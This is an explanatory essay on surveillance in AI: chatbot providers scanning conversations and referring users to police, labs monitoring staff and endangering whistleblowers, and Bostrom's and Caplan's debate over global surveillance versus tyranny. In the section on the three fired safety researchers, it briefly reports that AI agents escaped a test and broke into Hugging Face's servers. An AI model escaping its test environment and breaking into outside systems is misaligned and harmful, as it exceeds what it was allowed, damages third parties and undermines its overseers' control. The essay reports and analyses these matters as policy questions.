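AI companies hold records of what everyone asks their chatbots and already search those records for signs of violence. If a threat looks serious enough, a company may voluntarily report the user to the police or another authority, which is called a referral. Pressure to refer more people increased in 2026 after a mass shooting in Canada, because OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account months earlier without telling the police.

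### From a flag to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company monitors ChatGPT users. Software scans what users write and how they behave, and flags anything that might break the rules. A trained reviewer then reads the flagged conversation along with the user's other recent activity. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for closer investigation. Banned users can appeal. In the most serious cases, OpenAI assesses the risk against set criteria, with advice from mental health experts, and notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

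OpenAI doesn't disclose how suspicious a message must be before its monitoring software flags it, how many flags reviewers dismiss or how many dangerous users the software misses. Anthropic is no more open, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's policies describe what the company may do, but not who decides, how quickly or by what standard. Without error rates, nobody outside the companies can tell how accurate their monitoring is.

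Closer monitoring would mostly mean using more context. OpenAI says that a message can seem harmless until it forms part of a pattern across several conversations. A question about a school's opening hours is more worrying if the user has spent months raging about its pupils. Context can also make a message less worrying, such as a question about poison from someone who has spent months drafting a crime novel. But to use this context, a company has to keep each person's conversations and link them.

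### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In 2025 OpenAI flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Staff considered alerting the police, the Wall Street Journal later reported, but the company decided against it and banned the account. Mother Jones (2026) reports that eight months later, on 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed two family members at home, then five children and an educator at a secondary school.

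OpenAI's chief executive apologised to the town in April, according to TechCrunch. The company has also changed how it describes its referral policy. In an earlier statement, quoted by Futurism, OpenAI said it "may" refer cases involving an imminent threat of serious physical harm. In April 2026 it said that it notifies the police of imminent and credible risks, and that its criteria are flexible because a user planning violence may never mention the target, the method or the timing. A shooting eight months away is hardly imminent in the ordinary sense, so whether such a case is referred depends largely on how flexibly reviewers apply the word.

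Tumbler Ridge is the strongest case for acting on what monitoring finds. A referral would have meant a police visit for one teenager, and it might have saved eight people. The case is a weaker argument for collecting more data, because OpenAI already had the conversations and its system had flagged them. Nobody can be sure that a referral would have prevented the shooting. Local police already knew about other worrying behaviour and might have done nothing more, or the ChatGPT messages might have persuaded them to act.

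### The people whom companies have reported

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. The company says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. It hasn't said which countries they went to, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. As evidence, it linked to news reports about two cases, which it could choose from the more than 200 referrals.

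One of those cases was still unresolved. *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026), a BBC News Brasil report, describes the case of a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. Over about two months, he sent ChatGPT messages that police read as a plan to kill his eight-year-old son, attack other people and then kill himself. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. Police arrested the farmer on 19 June because they believed he meant to kill the boy by the 20th.

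Oslobođenje's *Rekao je ChatGPT-ju da želi da ubije sina, a onda je uhapšen* (2026), a Serbian version of the BBC's reporting, gives both sides. Police found four bottles of unidentified substances and a rope tied in a noose, and the head of the state's cybercrime police station said the search had confirmed everything OpenAI reported. The farmer denies that he meant to hurt his son. His lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot, and that if this were a crime everyone would end up in prison. After 54 days in custody, he was released because of delays in the investigation, but he had to wear an electronic tag and was banned from contacting his son. By mid-September prosecutors hadn't charged him, and police were still trying to find out whether he had approached a hired killer, as he had told ChatGPT.

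OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages but not ChatGPT's replies, and it wouldn't tell the BBC why. Maíra Fernandes, a Brazilian lawyer, says the full exchange could show whether the chatbot merely responded to him or steered the conversation. OpenAI has a stake in the answer, which is a good reason for someone else to decide what investigators see.

Anthropic has reported users too, including some who threatened the company. One Friday afternoon in August 2026, a man told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned him and called the San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning. A spokesperson told The San Francisco Standard that the company's safeguards had worked as intended, Brinsa writes. The man told the newspaper he had been joking, and by 4 September police hadn't arrested him. Boguslaw,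 writing in The American Prospect, adds that Anthropic refused to show the police his messages, citing its own policy. Anthropic had good reason to take threats seriously, since days later security guards stopped a man in its lobby who said that an executive would be killed, but police can't properly assess a threat without being allowed to read it.

In late September a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude that she was going to shoot up the sheriff's office. About 20 hours later she wrote that she had a new gun. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that Anthropic's software flagged the messages, human reviewers read them and the company alerted the authorities. Deputies arrested her at home, according to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026). The charge of making written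 threats carries up to 15 years in prison. The sheriff said she had told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. Most people would want the police to check on someone who wrote those two messages, but it is less clear that she should face a long sentence for words the sheriff's office would probably never have seen if Anthropic hadn't passed them on.

Anthropic also gave the FBI the messages and personal data of a man in South Korea who had threatened its headquarters. South Korean police visited him and found nothing dangerous, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police*.

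At least one referral was clearly correct. Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* describes a Florida man who told ChatGPT that he would wait for his former girlfriend outside her gym with flowers and shoot her if she rejected him. He said he had bought three guns, and he was already harassing her with calls and messages. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and he pleaded guilty to charges including aggravated stalking.

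A handful of cases can't provide an error rate. Reporters hear about arrests much more often than about officers who knock on a door, apologise and leave. Even a complete list of outcomes would be hard to interpret. An early referral that prevents a killing can look just like a false alarm, because nobody gets hurt in either case.

### One user in a million

The low base rate makes this kind of monitoring very hard. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users. Suppose one in a million of them, or 1,200 people, is planning violence, and a monitor catches 90% of those 1,200. The table compares a monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else with one that wrongly flags 0.001%. It assumes that a reviewer spends ten minutes on each flag, upholds 90% of the correct flags and dismisses 99% of the false alarms. All these rates are invented.

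| Each week | 0.1% wrongly flagged | 0.001% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Correct hits | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| False alarms | 1.2 million | 12,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.09% | 8% |
| Full-time reviewers needed | about 5,000 | about 55 |
| Correct hits after review | 972 | 972 |
| False alarms after review | 12,000 | 120 |
| Share of referrals that are correct | 7% | 89% |

The second monitor makes a hundredth as many false alarms, but about 11 in 12 of the users it flags are still innocent. After human review, nearly nine in ten referrals are correct. This is a good argument for more accurate software, which also means that reviewers read far fewer innocent people's conversations.

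The results depend heavily on how many users are planning violence. If the figure is one in 100 million, the better monitor finds about 11 of them a week among the same 12,000 false alarms, and even after review only about one referral in 13 is correct. OpenAI's real referrals average about 15 a week, compared with more than 1,000 in the example. The difference may be because plans for violence are much rarer than one in a million, because few people reveal them to ChatGPT, or because OpenAI refers only a small part of what it finds. OpenAI's published figures don't show which explanation is right.

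A flag is much more likely to be correct if the police already have some reason to worry about the person. Suppose one in 1,000 of those people is planning violence. Even the worse monitor's flags would then be correct about 47% of the time within that group, compared with 0.09% among all users. This is why a referral might have mattered in Tumbler Ridge, and also why it would be tempting to link police files with chatbot records. A referral links them for one person at a time, which is much safer than giving either side the other's whole list.

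### What can human review put right?

Reviewers are good at correcting mistakes that context can resolve. They can usually recognise a screenplay, a history essay or a frightened person quoting someone else's threat. But they see only the words, so they can't tell a joke from a real plan when both are worded the same way.

The table therefore probably makes human review look too reliable. Suppose half of the better monitor's 12,000 false alarms would convince anyone who read them. Reviewers would uphold those 6,000 and about 60 of the rest, so only about one referral in seven would be correct, instead of nearly nine in ten. Reviewers also can't tell who is typing. Futurism points out the danger of swatting, in which someone impersonates another person and makes threats so that armed police go to the victim's home.

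Reviewers also cannot find the people the software misses. In the example, the software misses 120 people who are planning violence, and reviewers wrongly dismiss another 108. A careful plotter can avoid the monitor by saying nothing or using a model that runs on their own computer.

Police can discover things that a reviewer can't, such as whether someone owns a gun, but their inquiries can harm an innocent person. The right threshold for a referral depends on how severe that harm is. If missing a real plot is 1,000 times as bad as referring an innocent person, it makes sense to refer anyone with more than about a one in 1,000 chance of being a plotter. That threshold might be reasonable if the police only have a short, polite conversation with each person. If they held every innocent person for 54 days, as they held the Brazilian farmer, innocent people referred at those odds would spend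 a total of about 148 years in custody for each plotter caught.

A company is likely to set the threshold too low, because it takes the blame for a missed attack while a stranger suffers most of the harm from a false alarm. The risk of losing users who care about privacy is a reason to set it higher, but probably a weaker one after a massacre. A law that punished companies only for failing to report would make the imbalance worse. Patricia Peck, a specialist in digital law, thinks companies may sometimes have a legal duty to report a specific threat, but she also warns against excessive monitoring, according to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026).

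Companies can respond more mildly when the evidence is weaker. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will soon be able to end a conversation if the user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. OpenAI already alerts parents with linked accounts if it closes their teenager's account over violence. An innocent user whose chat is interrupted loses a few minutes. But a ban can leave a company knowing less about a dangerous person, who may go elsewhere, and Van Rootselaar's ban didn't prevent the shooting.

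### If the monitor were perfect

Suppose a monitor flagged everyone who was planning violence and nobody else. A flag still wouldn't prove that someone was going to attack, because some of those people would have changed their minds without police intervention. Other harms would remain even if every flag led to a fair and gentle response.

Governments could demand the same records for other purposes. According to Dellinger, Anthropic says it gives them users' information only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or physical harm. Legal process protects users well where courts are independent and the laws are decent. Elsewhere, a valid order might require the company to identify everyone who had asked about leaving the state religion or organising a strike. The Texas sheriff's office that searched number-plate records for a woman who had had an abortion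 would have learned far more from her conversations with a chatbot.

Monitoring causes only part of this danger. Many users want to keep their old conversations, so the records would often exist anyway. A company can also scan messages as they arrive and then delete them, as some business customers already require. But a monitor that looks for patterns over several months needs an archive. It also produces a list of users the company considers dangerous, which a government could obtain without searching a billion people's chats.

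AI companies could also start referring more kinds of behaviour to the police. OpenAI's rules prohibit harassment, destruction of property and "illicit activity" as well as violence. The company says it notifies the police about imminent risks of harm to others, but it could extend referrals to these other offences by changing its policy. There would be good arguments for some extensions, such as reporting a user who is defrauding pensioners, but each would be another change of purpose.

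Anthropic's physical security team shows how broad such categories can become. Boguslaw found a company job advertisement for someone to investigate threats including terrorism, crime and "activism". Security staff once received an hour's warning that a protest had moved and took an executive in through a hotel's service entrance, which harmed nobody. The team watches for trouble outside the company, and there is no evidence that it searches Claude conversations for activists. But a company that can read its critics' private conversations shouldn't be the only judge of which critics are threats.

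People who need help might also stop asking for it. In April 2026 an armed French police unit arrested a man in Strasbourg after the FBI reported that he had asked ChatGPT about getting a gun to kill an intelligence agent. Particle News reports that police found no weapon and prosecutors dropped the case, but doctors kept the man, who had a history of psychiatric problems, in hospital against his will. That may have been the right treatment for him, but someone else with violent thoughts could read about his case and decide never to mention those thoughts to a chatbot, which might have calmed the person down or told them where to find a doctor.

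Therapists face a similar conflict. Since a 1976 court case, therapists in California have had a duty to protect anyone a patient seriously threatens, and many patients still confide in them. But a therapist can explain the rule, ask what the patient meant and judge the answer in person before calling anyone. A chatbot user may not know that a reviewer is reading, and usually can't explain before the company calls the police.

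A perfect monitor wouldn't report someone who had violent thoughts but no plan. That might not reassure a person who was too frightened by her own thoughts to feel sure of her intentions, or one who disliked being watched. A clear public account of what companies report would help, though it might also teach some plotters what to avoid writing. OpenAI says its first safety report, due in early 2027, will include anonymised examples of how violence-related harm appears on its service. OpenAI could reassure more people by adding examples of alarming conversations that its reviewers read and decided not to report.

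## Does closer monitoring of staff make AI labs safer?

AI companies also monitor their own employees, who can do far more damage than most users. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run it without the company's safeguards and without the company seeing what it is used for. An employee could also misuse a model without stealing it, perhaps by using an unreleased version for a cyberattack or by secretly training it to help a small group seize power. Unlike most users, staff expect some monitoring when they take the job.

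Employees are often the first to know when a lab does something dangerous. A system that catches an engineer selling secrets may also catch a researcher warning a regulator.

### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company worked out that someone had installed it about two days earlier, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). On 9 October, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations.

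OpenAI fired Alfozan and said its own AI models had helped identify him, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026). Security cameras had recorded him near the room on several dates, though he wasn't authorized to attend meetings there. A court filing says he had used an employee AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and that a Saudi royal had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. These details come from a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

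The case is unresolved. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reported that a judge granted Alfozan $1 million bail in November, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government. Prosecutors then asked the court to return him to custody, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a judge would hear the request on 3 December.

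If the allegations are true, the threat from insiders is real, and records of what staff do can help to identify a culprit. But the investigation started when somebody found a device, and the company could then concentrate on one room and a few days. The case therefore supports keeping door and camera records much more than it supports reading everyone's messages. OpenAI said it had no sign that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

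Restricting what employees can see might have helped more than watching them. Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. The company kept most of its code in one large store, where anyone with access could see details of projects unrelated to their work. The store's complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it quickly. OpenAI says it keeps its weights and much of its most sensitive work elsewhere, under strict controls. After Alfozan's arrest, researchers called for tighter limits on employees' access (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*).

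The public knows about these weaknesses because five insiders described them to a reporter. A company determined to stop leaks would have wanted to find those insiders.

### Hiring spy-catchers

The labs are hiring more people to look for spies. The table shows hires for counterintelligence jobs. Reuters compiled the figures from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, and Ma (2026) reports them in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*.

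| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | not given | 9 | 22 |

Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. Some involve tracking foreign hackers, so the figures overstate the growth in monitoring of staff. But *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own employees. The company told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs, and that foreign governments or competitors might pressure staff after they joined.

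According to Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese article on this hiring, Anthropic's internal risk investigators follow up software alerts, examine logs and hold "sensitive interviews" with employees. The company expects them to use Claude to work faster. Verkada's chief security officer recommends going further by checking applicants' finances and social media and, if necessary, using lie detector tests.

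Research on other workplaces gives reasons for caution. In *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management*, Gelman, Hastings and colleagues (2026) reviewed 120 sources and accepted that employers need focused monitoring. But they found that careless employees outnumber malicious ones, and warned that too many alerts can hide the few that matter. They also cite a figure from DTEX that 15% of departing employees took sensitive intellectual property. DTEX sells software for detecting such theft, so it benefits if employers think the problem is common.

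Employers also change what they use monitoring for. Barclays installed software that gave managers anonymous figures on how long staff worked at their desks, and later extended it to track individuals. Amazon used handheld scanners in its French warehouses to measure how fast each worker scanned items, and the French privacy regulator fined the company €32 million. At H&M in Nuremberg, managers kept notes on employees' health and family problems. The notes were discovered when the company accidentally exposed the files on its network. These cases show how easily an employer can extend a system once it has the data, although none of these companies was looking for whistleblowers.

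### A tool for finding leakers

In February 2026 The Information reported, citing one unnamed person, that OpenAI's security team used a special version of ChatGPT to look for the sources of news stories. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the team gives the tool a published article. The tool then searches internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails for the same information, and suggests possible sources by showing who had access to that information. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

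Linking access records can quickly narrow the search for a leaker. Suppose an article contains three secret facts, each from a different document, and 200, 150 and 90 employees have opened those documents. Perhaps only four have opened all three. The leaker might still be a fifth person, who heard the facts at lunch. The company would then wrongly suspect four people, each of whom would find it hard to prove that they hadn't leaked the facts.

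Better software could correct many of these mistakes and still endanger whistleblowers. In an invented example, a lab has 5,000 employees, of whom two are spies and 20 have told outsiders about unsafe conduct. Both groups read documents outside their usual work and then contact outsiders privately, so the software flags them at the same rate.

| | Older software | Better software |
|---|---|---|
| Share of spies and whistleblowers flagged | 90% | 99% |
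| Share of other staff flagged | 1% | 0.01% |
| Spies flagged | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Whistleblowers flagged | 18 | 19.8 |
| Other staff flagged | about 50 | about 0.5 |

The better software clears nearly everyone who has told outsiders nothing, which helps them. But it still flags ten whistleblowers for every spy, and the whistleblowers can no longer hide among 50 colleagues. If the executives want to find anyone who talks to outsiders, the software has flagged these 20 people correctly.

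The result depends on whistleblowers and spies looking alike, and they often don't. A whistleblower doesn't need to copy a model's weights, and a lab can look for theft of the weights without reading anyone's messages. A trillion weights stored at one byte each fill a terabyte, so a lab can watch for unusually large transfers from the machines that hold them. Watching transfers wouldn't protect an important idea about model design, though, because an employee could explain it in a short message.

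### Three safety researchers lose their jobs

News broke on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company first said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. OpenAI later called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and denied that it had fired them for raising safety concerns or speaking out.

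The researchers replied on 8 October with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, denying that they had mishandled information. Much of the dispute concerns contact with outside evaluators. In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, to investigate. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak said the company told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.

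Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email because an IT error had given her access to it, and that she reported it within minutes. If her account is accurate, better access controls would have prevented the problem.

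Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI suspected the researchers of giving details of its model designs to an outside expert over the messaging app Signal. Huxiu, citing foreign media, reports that the security team found the chats by examining the researchers' personal phones, but that the app had already deleted the messages. None of these accounts says that OpenAI used its leak-finding version of ChatGPT in the investigation.

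The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A lab can have good reason to keep a model's design secret even from a well-meaning expert, and OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish. But it hasn't said what information the researchers shared or which rule they broke. The missing messages might have proved the company's case or cleared the researchers. More data would have helped here if someone independent could have read it.

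The dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking even if they were justified. In the letter, the researchers said that communications about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak" (Bot Mutiny, *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing*, 2026). *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) also reports their warning of a chilling effect. The researchers have an interest in saying this, and nobody has measured the effect. Still, an employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't be sure how to avoid it, and the safest course is to tell evaluators less.

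In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, who help AI whistleblowers speak out, side with the researchers. They point out that two days before the dismissals became public, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord that committed companies to working with an outside auditor or evaluator. They argue that OpenAI polices its safety staff more strictly than its own conduct. The timing shows why OpenAI needs a clear rule about what its staff may tell an evaluator, though it doesn't show that the dismissals were unfair.

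### Why it matters who is watching

Outsiders can discover some accidents without help from staff. Hugging Face noticed that someone had broken into its servers, and Koch and his co-writers say that outside investigators found at least one other incident before OpenAI disclosed it. But an outsider is unlikely to notice a cancelled safety test, an ignored warning or an order to give a model a secret loyalty. In early 2023 a hacker stole details of OpenAI's technology from an internal forum. Huxiu recounts that OpenAI told its staff but not the public or the police, and that the public learned of the theft the next year from press reports based on insiders' accounts.

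If ten employees know about a danger and each has a 20% probability of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 89%. If fear of monitoring lowers each probability to 5%, the chance falls to 40%. These figures hold only if the employees decide independently, and in practice one person's silence may encourage another's. Tighter access controls can also make a report less likely, because fewer people know about the danger. If only three people know, the chance is 49% even when nobody is afraid and each still has a 20% probability of reporting it.

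Executives are often the people a whistleblower would report. If they also run the monitoring, they can find out which employee is collecting evidence against them, take away that employee's access and prepare a reason to fire them. Even if executives rarely do this, employees who know they could may keep quiet. Logs that a lab keeps to oversee its AI agents also record the instructions staff give those agents.

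Employees may also move their conversations to places the company can't see. Workers in Bernstein's phone factory experiment hid useful methods from their managers, and researchers who distrust their employer might similarly discuss safety problems only on private apps. The security team would then see less of what it needs, and managers would hear less about problems they could fix.

Watching only junior staff would also miss a serious security risk, because executives know more secrets than most engineers do. Ma recounts that in November 2026 the chief executive of a chip company lost his post after admitting to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspect of spying for China. China denies any espionage, and the company's board doesn't think its secrets were compromised. A security recruiter quoted by Huxiu says that security teams have no veto over executives, who can do as they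 like.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone with suitable authority inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to employees who report through it.

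The law has large gaps. It covers only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not help a contractor or an engineer who finds a problem by chance. The danger must also involve a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Older California law protects employees more broadly when they report illegal conduct, but a lab can take a reckless risk without breaking any law.

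SB 53 also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or to independent evaluators such as METR. Even if the three OpenAI researchers had told an outside expert about a serious danger, the law might not have protected them.

US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report serious dangers from AI to regulators, Congress or managers, even when the company has broken no law. Workers punished for such reports could seek reinstatement and double back pay. But the bill wouldn't protect a researcher who went to an evaluator or a newspaper.

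European rules are broader in this respect. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of its AI Act, and it protects contractors, job applicants and former employees as well as current staff. It can also protect someone who goes public, for example if the authorities fail to act on a report or if the public faces imminent danger. But the AI Act mostly exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The directive may also do little to protect a researcher in San Francisco with an American employment contract.

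All these laws deal mainly with what a company does to a whistleblower and put few limits on how it finds one. American employers can generally read messages on their own systems. Gelman and colleagues count 28 states with some form of workplace privacy law. Maine's new law requires employers to tell staff about monitoring and its purpose, and Illinois bars employers from demanding access to personal accounts. California has a similar rule for personal social media but makes an exception for investigations of misconduct, and a company would probably describe a search for a leaker as one.

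### Protected channels and watched executives

A reporting channel protects people better if the company doesn't run it. An employee who uses an anonymous form on a company laptop may leave a record in the same logs that the security team searches. A regulator or an independent body could receive reports directly, and the law could forbid companies from trying to identify the people who make them. Spies might pose as whistleblowers, but a channel that leads only to a regulator would be a poor way to send secrets abroad.

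Labs could also agree in writing what their staff may tell evaluators and name someone who can answer questions quickly. A researcher who followed that advice would have a good defence, and the company could more easily show that someone had knowingly broken the rules.

Security staff would still sometimes need to search employees' messages. A lab could require a specific suspicion and approval from a board committee that executives don't control, with an exception for emergencies. It could record each search and the reason for it, and let an outside auditor read the full record. Waiting for approval might give a thief time to escape, so the lab should be able to suspend someone's access to the model weights immediately, without reading their messages.

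The same rules should apply to executives. Their access to weights and their instructions to AI agents should appear in the logs, and the security team should be able to take a concern about the chief executive directly to the board. Going to the board would help only if it were independent enough to act and the chief executive couldn't fire the head of security for doing so.

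## Can governments watch AI development closely without gaining too much power?

Even a lab that watches its own staff well can take risks that fall mostly on outsiders. That gives governments a reason to watch AI development too. But governments already control police forces and armies, so they could do more harm with what they learn than a company could.

### The case for watching everyone

The best-known argument for extreme surveillance comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

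His main example is an imaginary history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Suppose instead that anyone could have built one from glass, metal and a battery. Scientists couldn't have kept the method secret for long, because others would have rediscovered it. Governments couldn't have removed all the glass and metal from the world. Threats of punishment would have failed against people who didn't care what happened to them. The police would have had to catch each attacker before the bomb went off.

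They would also have to be almost perfect. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion people, that is at least 8,000 attackers. If the police stopped 99% of them, at least 80 attackers would each still destroy a city. To expect fewer than one success, the police would have to stop nearly 99.99%.

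Other black balls, such as a weapon that guaranteed victory to whoever struck first, would tempt governments to use them. Watching citizens wouldn't do much to prevent that, so Bostrom argues that the world would need global governance strong enough to bind every state. A cheap way to start a pandemic might require both surveillance and global governance, because one country that refused to police its people could endanger everyone.

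He hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world greatly strengthens its policing or global governance. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom also describes a possible form of very intensive policing in which everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI would interpret the recordings in real time and send anything suspicious to an officer, who could question the wearer or dispatch a drone or the police. Software would blur intimate body parts, and both people and AI would watch for abuse by the officers. Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person a year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world output.

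Bostrom doesn't recommend building the surveillance system. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it's false. His paper offers one reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, leaves out most of the reasons against, and gives no overall verdict. But he warns against waiting for the danger to appear, because a recipe for mass destruction could spread within days and the system would take years to build. A government could build it early and leave it mostly unused, which Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He accepts that this is risky even if nobody intends to put the system into full use.

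In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

### A tyranny with no outside world

Bryan Caplan, another economist, had already made the main opposing argument in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). He asked why totalitarian rule in the Soviet Union and China hadn't lasted longer. He argued that it ended because later leaders, such as Deng and Gorbachev, were no longer willing to accept the harm it caused. He rejected economic failure as the explanation because both governments were most secure when they were starving millions of people. Officials had also lost faith in the system because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could cut itself off from those countries,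 but it would then fall behind them.

Under a totalitarian world government, people would have no freer countries to envy, and the government would have no rivals to fall behind. Caplan's argument therefore applies mainly to the global governance in Bostrom's remedy. Caplan thought better surveillance alone was unlikely to make a tyranny last longer, because a government could already keep a country afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. He thought the real threat to such a regime came from secret sceptics within the ruling party, whom surveillance would do little to expose.

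That last point is weaker now that AI could read every official's messages, though an ambitious sceptic who knew about the monitoring could keep quiet for decades. A permanent tyranny would still be hard to establish. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out that a regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change.

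Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000. His estimate fell to 0.1% if the number of countries doesn't decrease, and rose to 25% if only one country remains. He presented these numbers as guesses, and in a post on Econlib (2008) he wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility. The gap between 0.1% and 25% may overstate the danger of uniting countries, because whatever united them, such as a conquest, might make tyranny more likely.

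### Which risk is worse?

Caplan and Bostrom agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Caplan would accept a small chance of totalitarianism if humanity were doomed without decisive action. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots and that a captured world government could end political progress. The choice between their positions depends on how likely each disaster is and how long it would last.

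*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes a disaster that affects about a tenth of the world's population as catastrophic but recoverable. It classes a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential risk, because humanity could never recover its full potential.

Suppose, for illustration, that surveillance cuts the chance of devastation by five percentage points, and that devastation would halve the value of everyone's life for 50 years, a loss of 25 good years each. A tyranny would also halve the value of life for as long as it lasted. Surveillance is then the better choice if it raises the probability of tyranny by less than 2.5 divided by the number of years the tyranny would last.

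| Average length of the tyranny | Good years lost | Highest added risk of tyranny worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 25 | 5% |
| 200 years | 100 | 1.25% |
| 1,000 years | 500 | 0.25% |

A tyranny with a 1% chance of collapsing each year lasts 100 years on average, and one with a 0.1% chance lasts 1,000. The answer changes if surveillance would prevent extinction. If humanity could expect 20,000 good years if it survived, cutting the risk of extinction by five percentage points would be worth 1,000 of them, twice the loss from a 1,000-year tyranny that was sure to happen. The example leaves out the everyday harms of surveillance, such as self-censorship, and its everyday benefits, such as less crime.

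Nobody has measured the real numbers, because no society has yet drawn a black ball and no government has ruled the whole world or watched everyone through a tag. The evidence from China shows that surveillance can help a government stay in power, but it covers only one country for about two decades. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) decline to give a probability of extinction and argue that every step from a first failure to a permanent loss needs its own evidence. Predictions of permanent tyranny should also have evidence for each step.

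### Watching data centres instead of people

A government can avoid part of this dilemma by watching only the places where a black ball is most likely to appear. Bostrom suggests starting there, for example by monitoring scientists in certain biology labs more closely.

The obvious places to watch AI development are large data centres. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued early on, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Their reasons were that regulators can detect large clusters of chips, count the chips and deny them to particular buyers, and that very few companies make the most advanced ones. They also warned that such controls could invade privacy and concentrate power, and recommended leaving small-scale computing alone.

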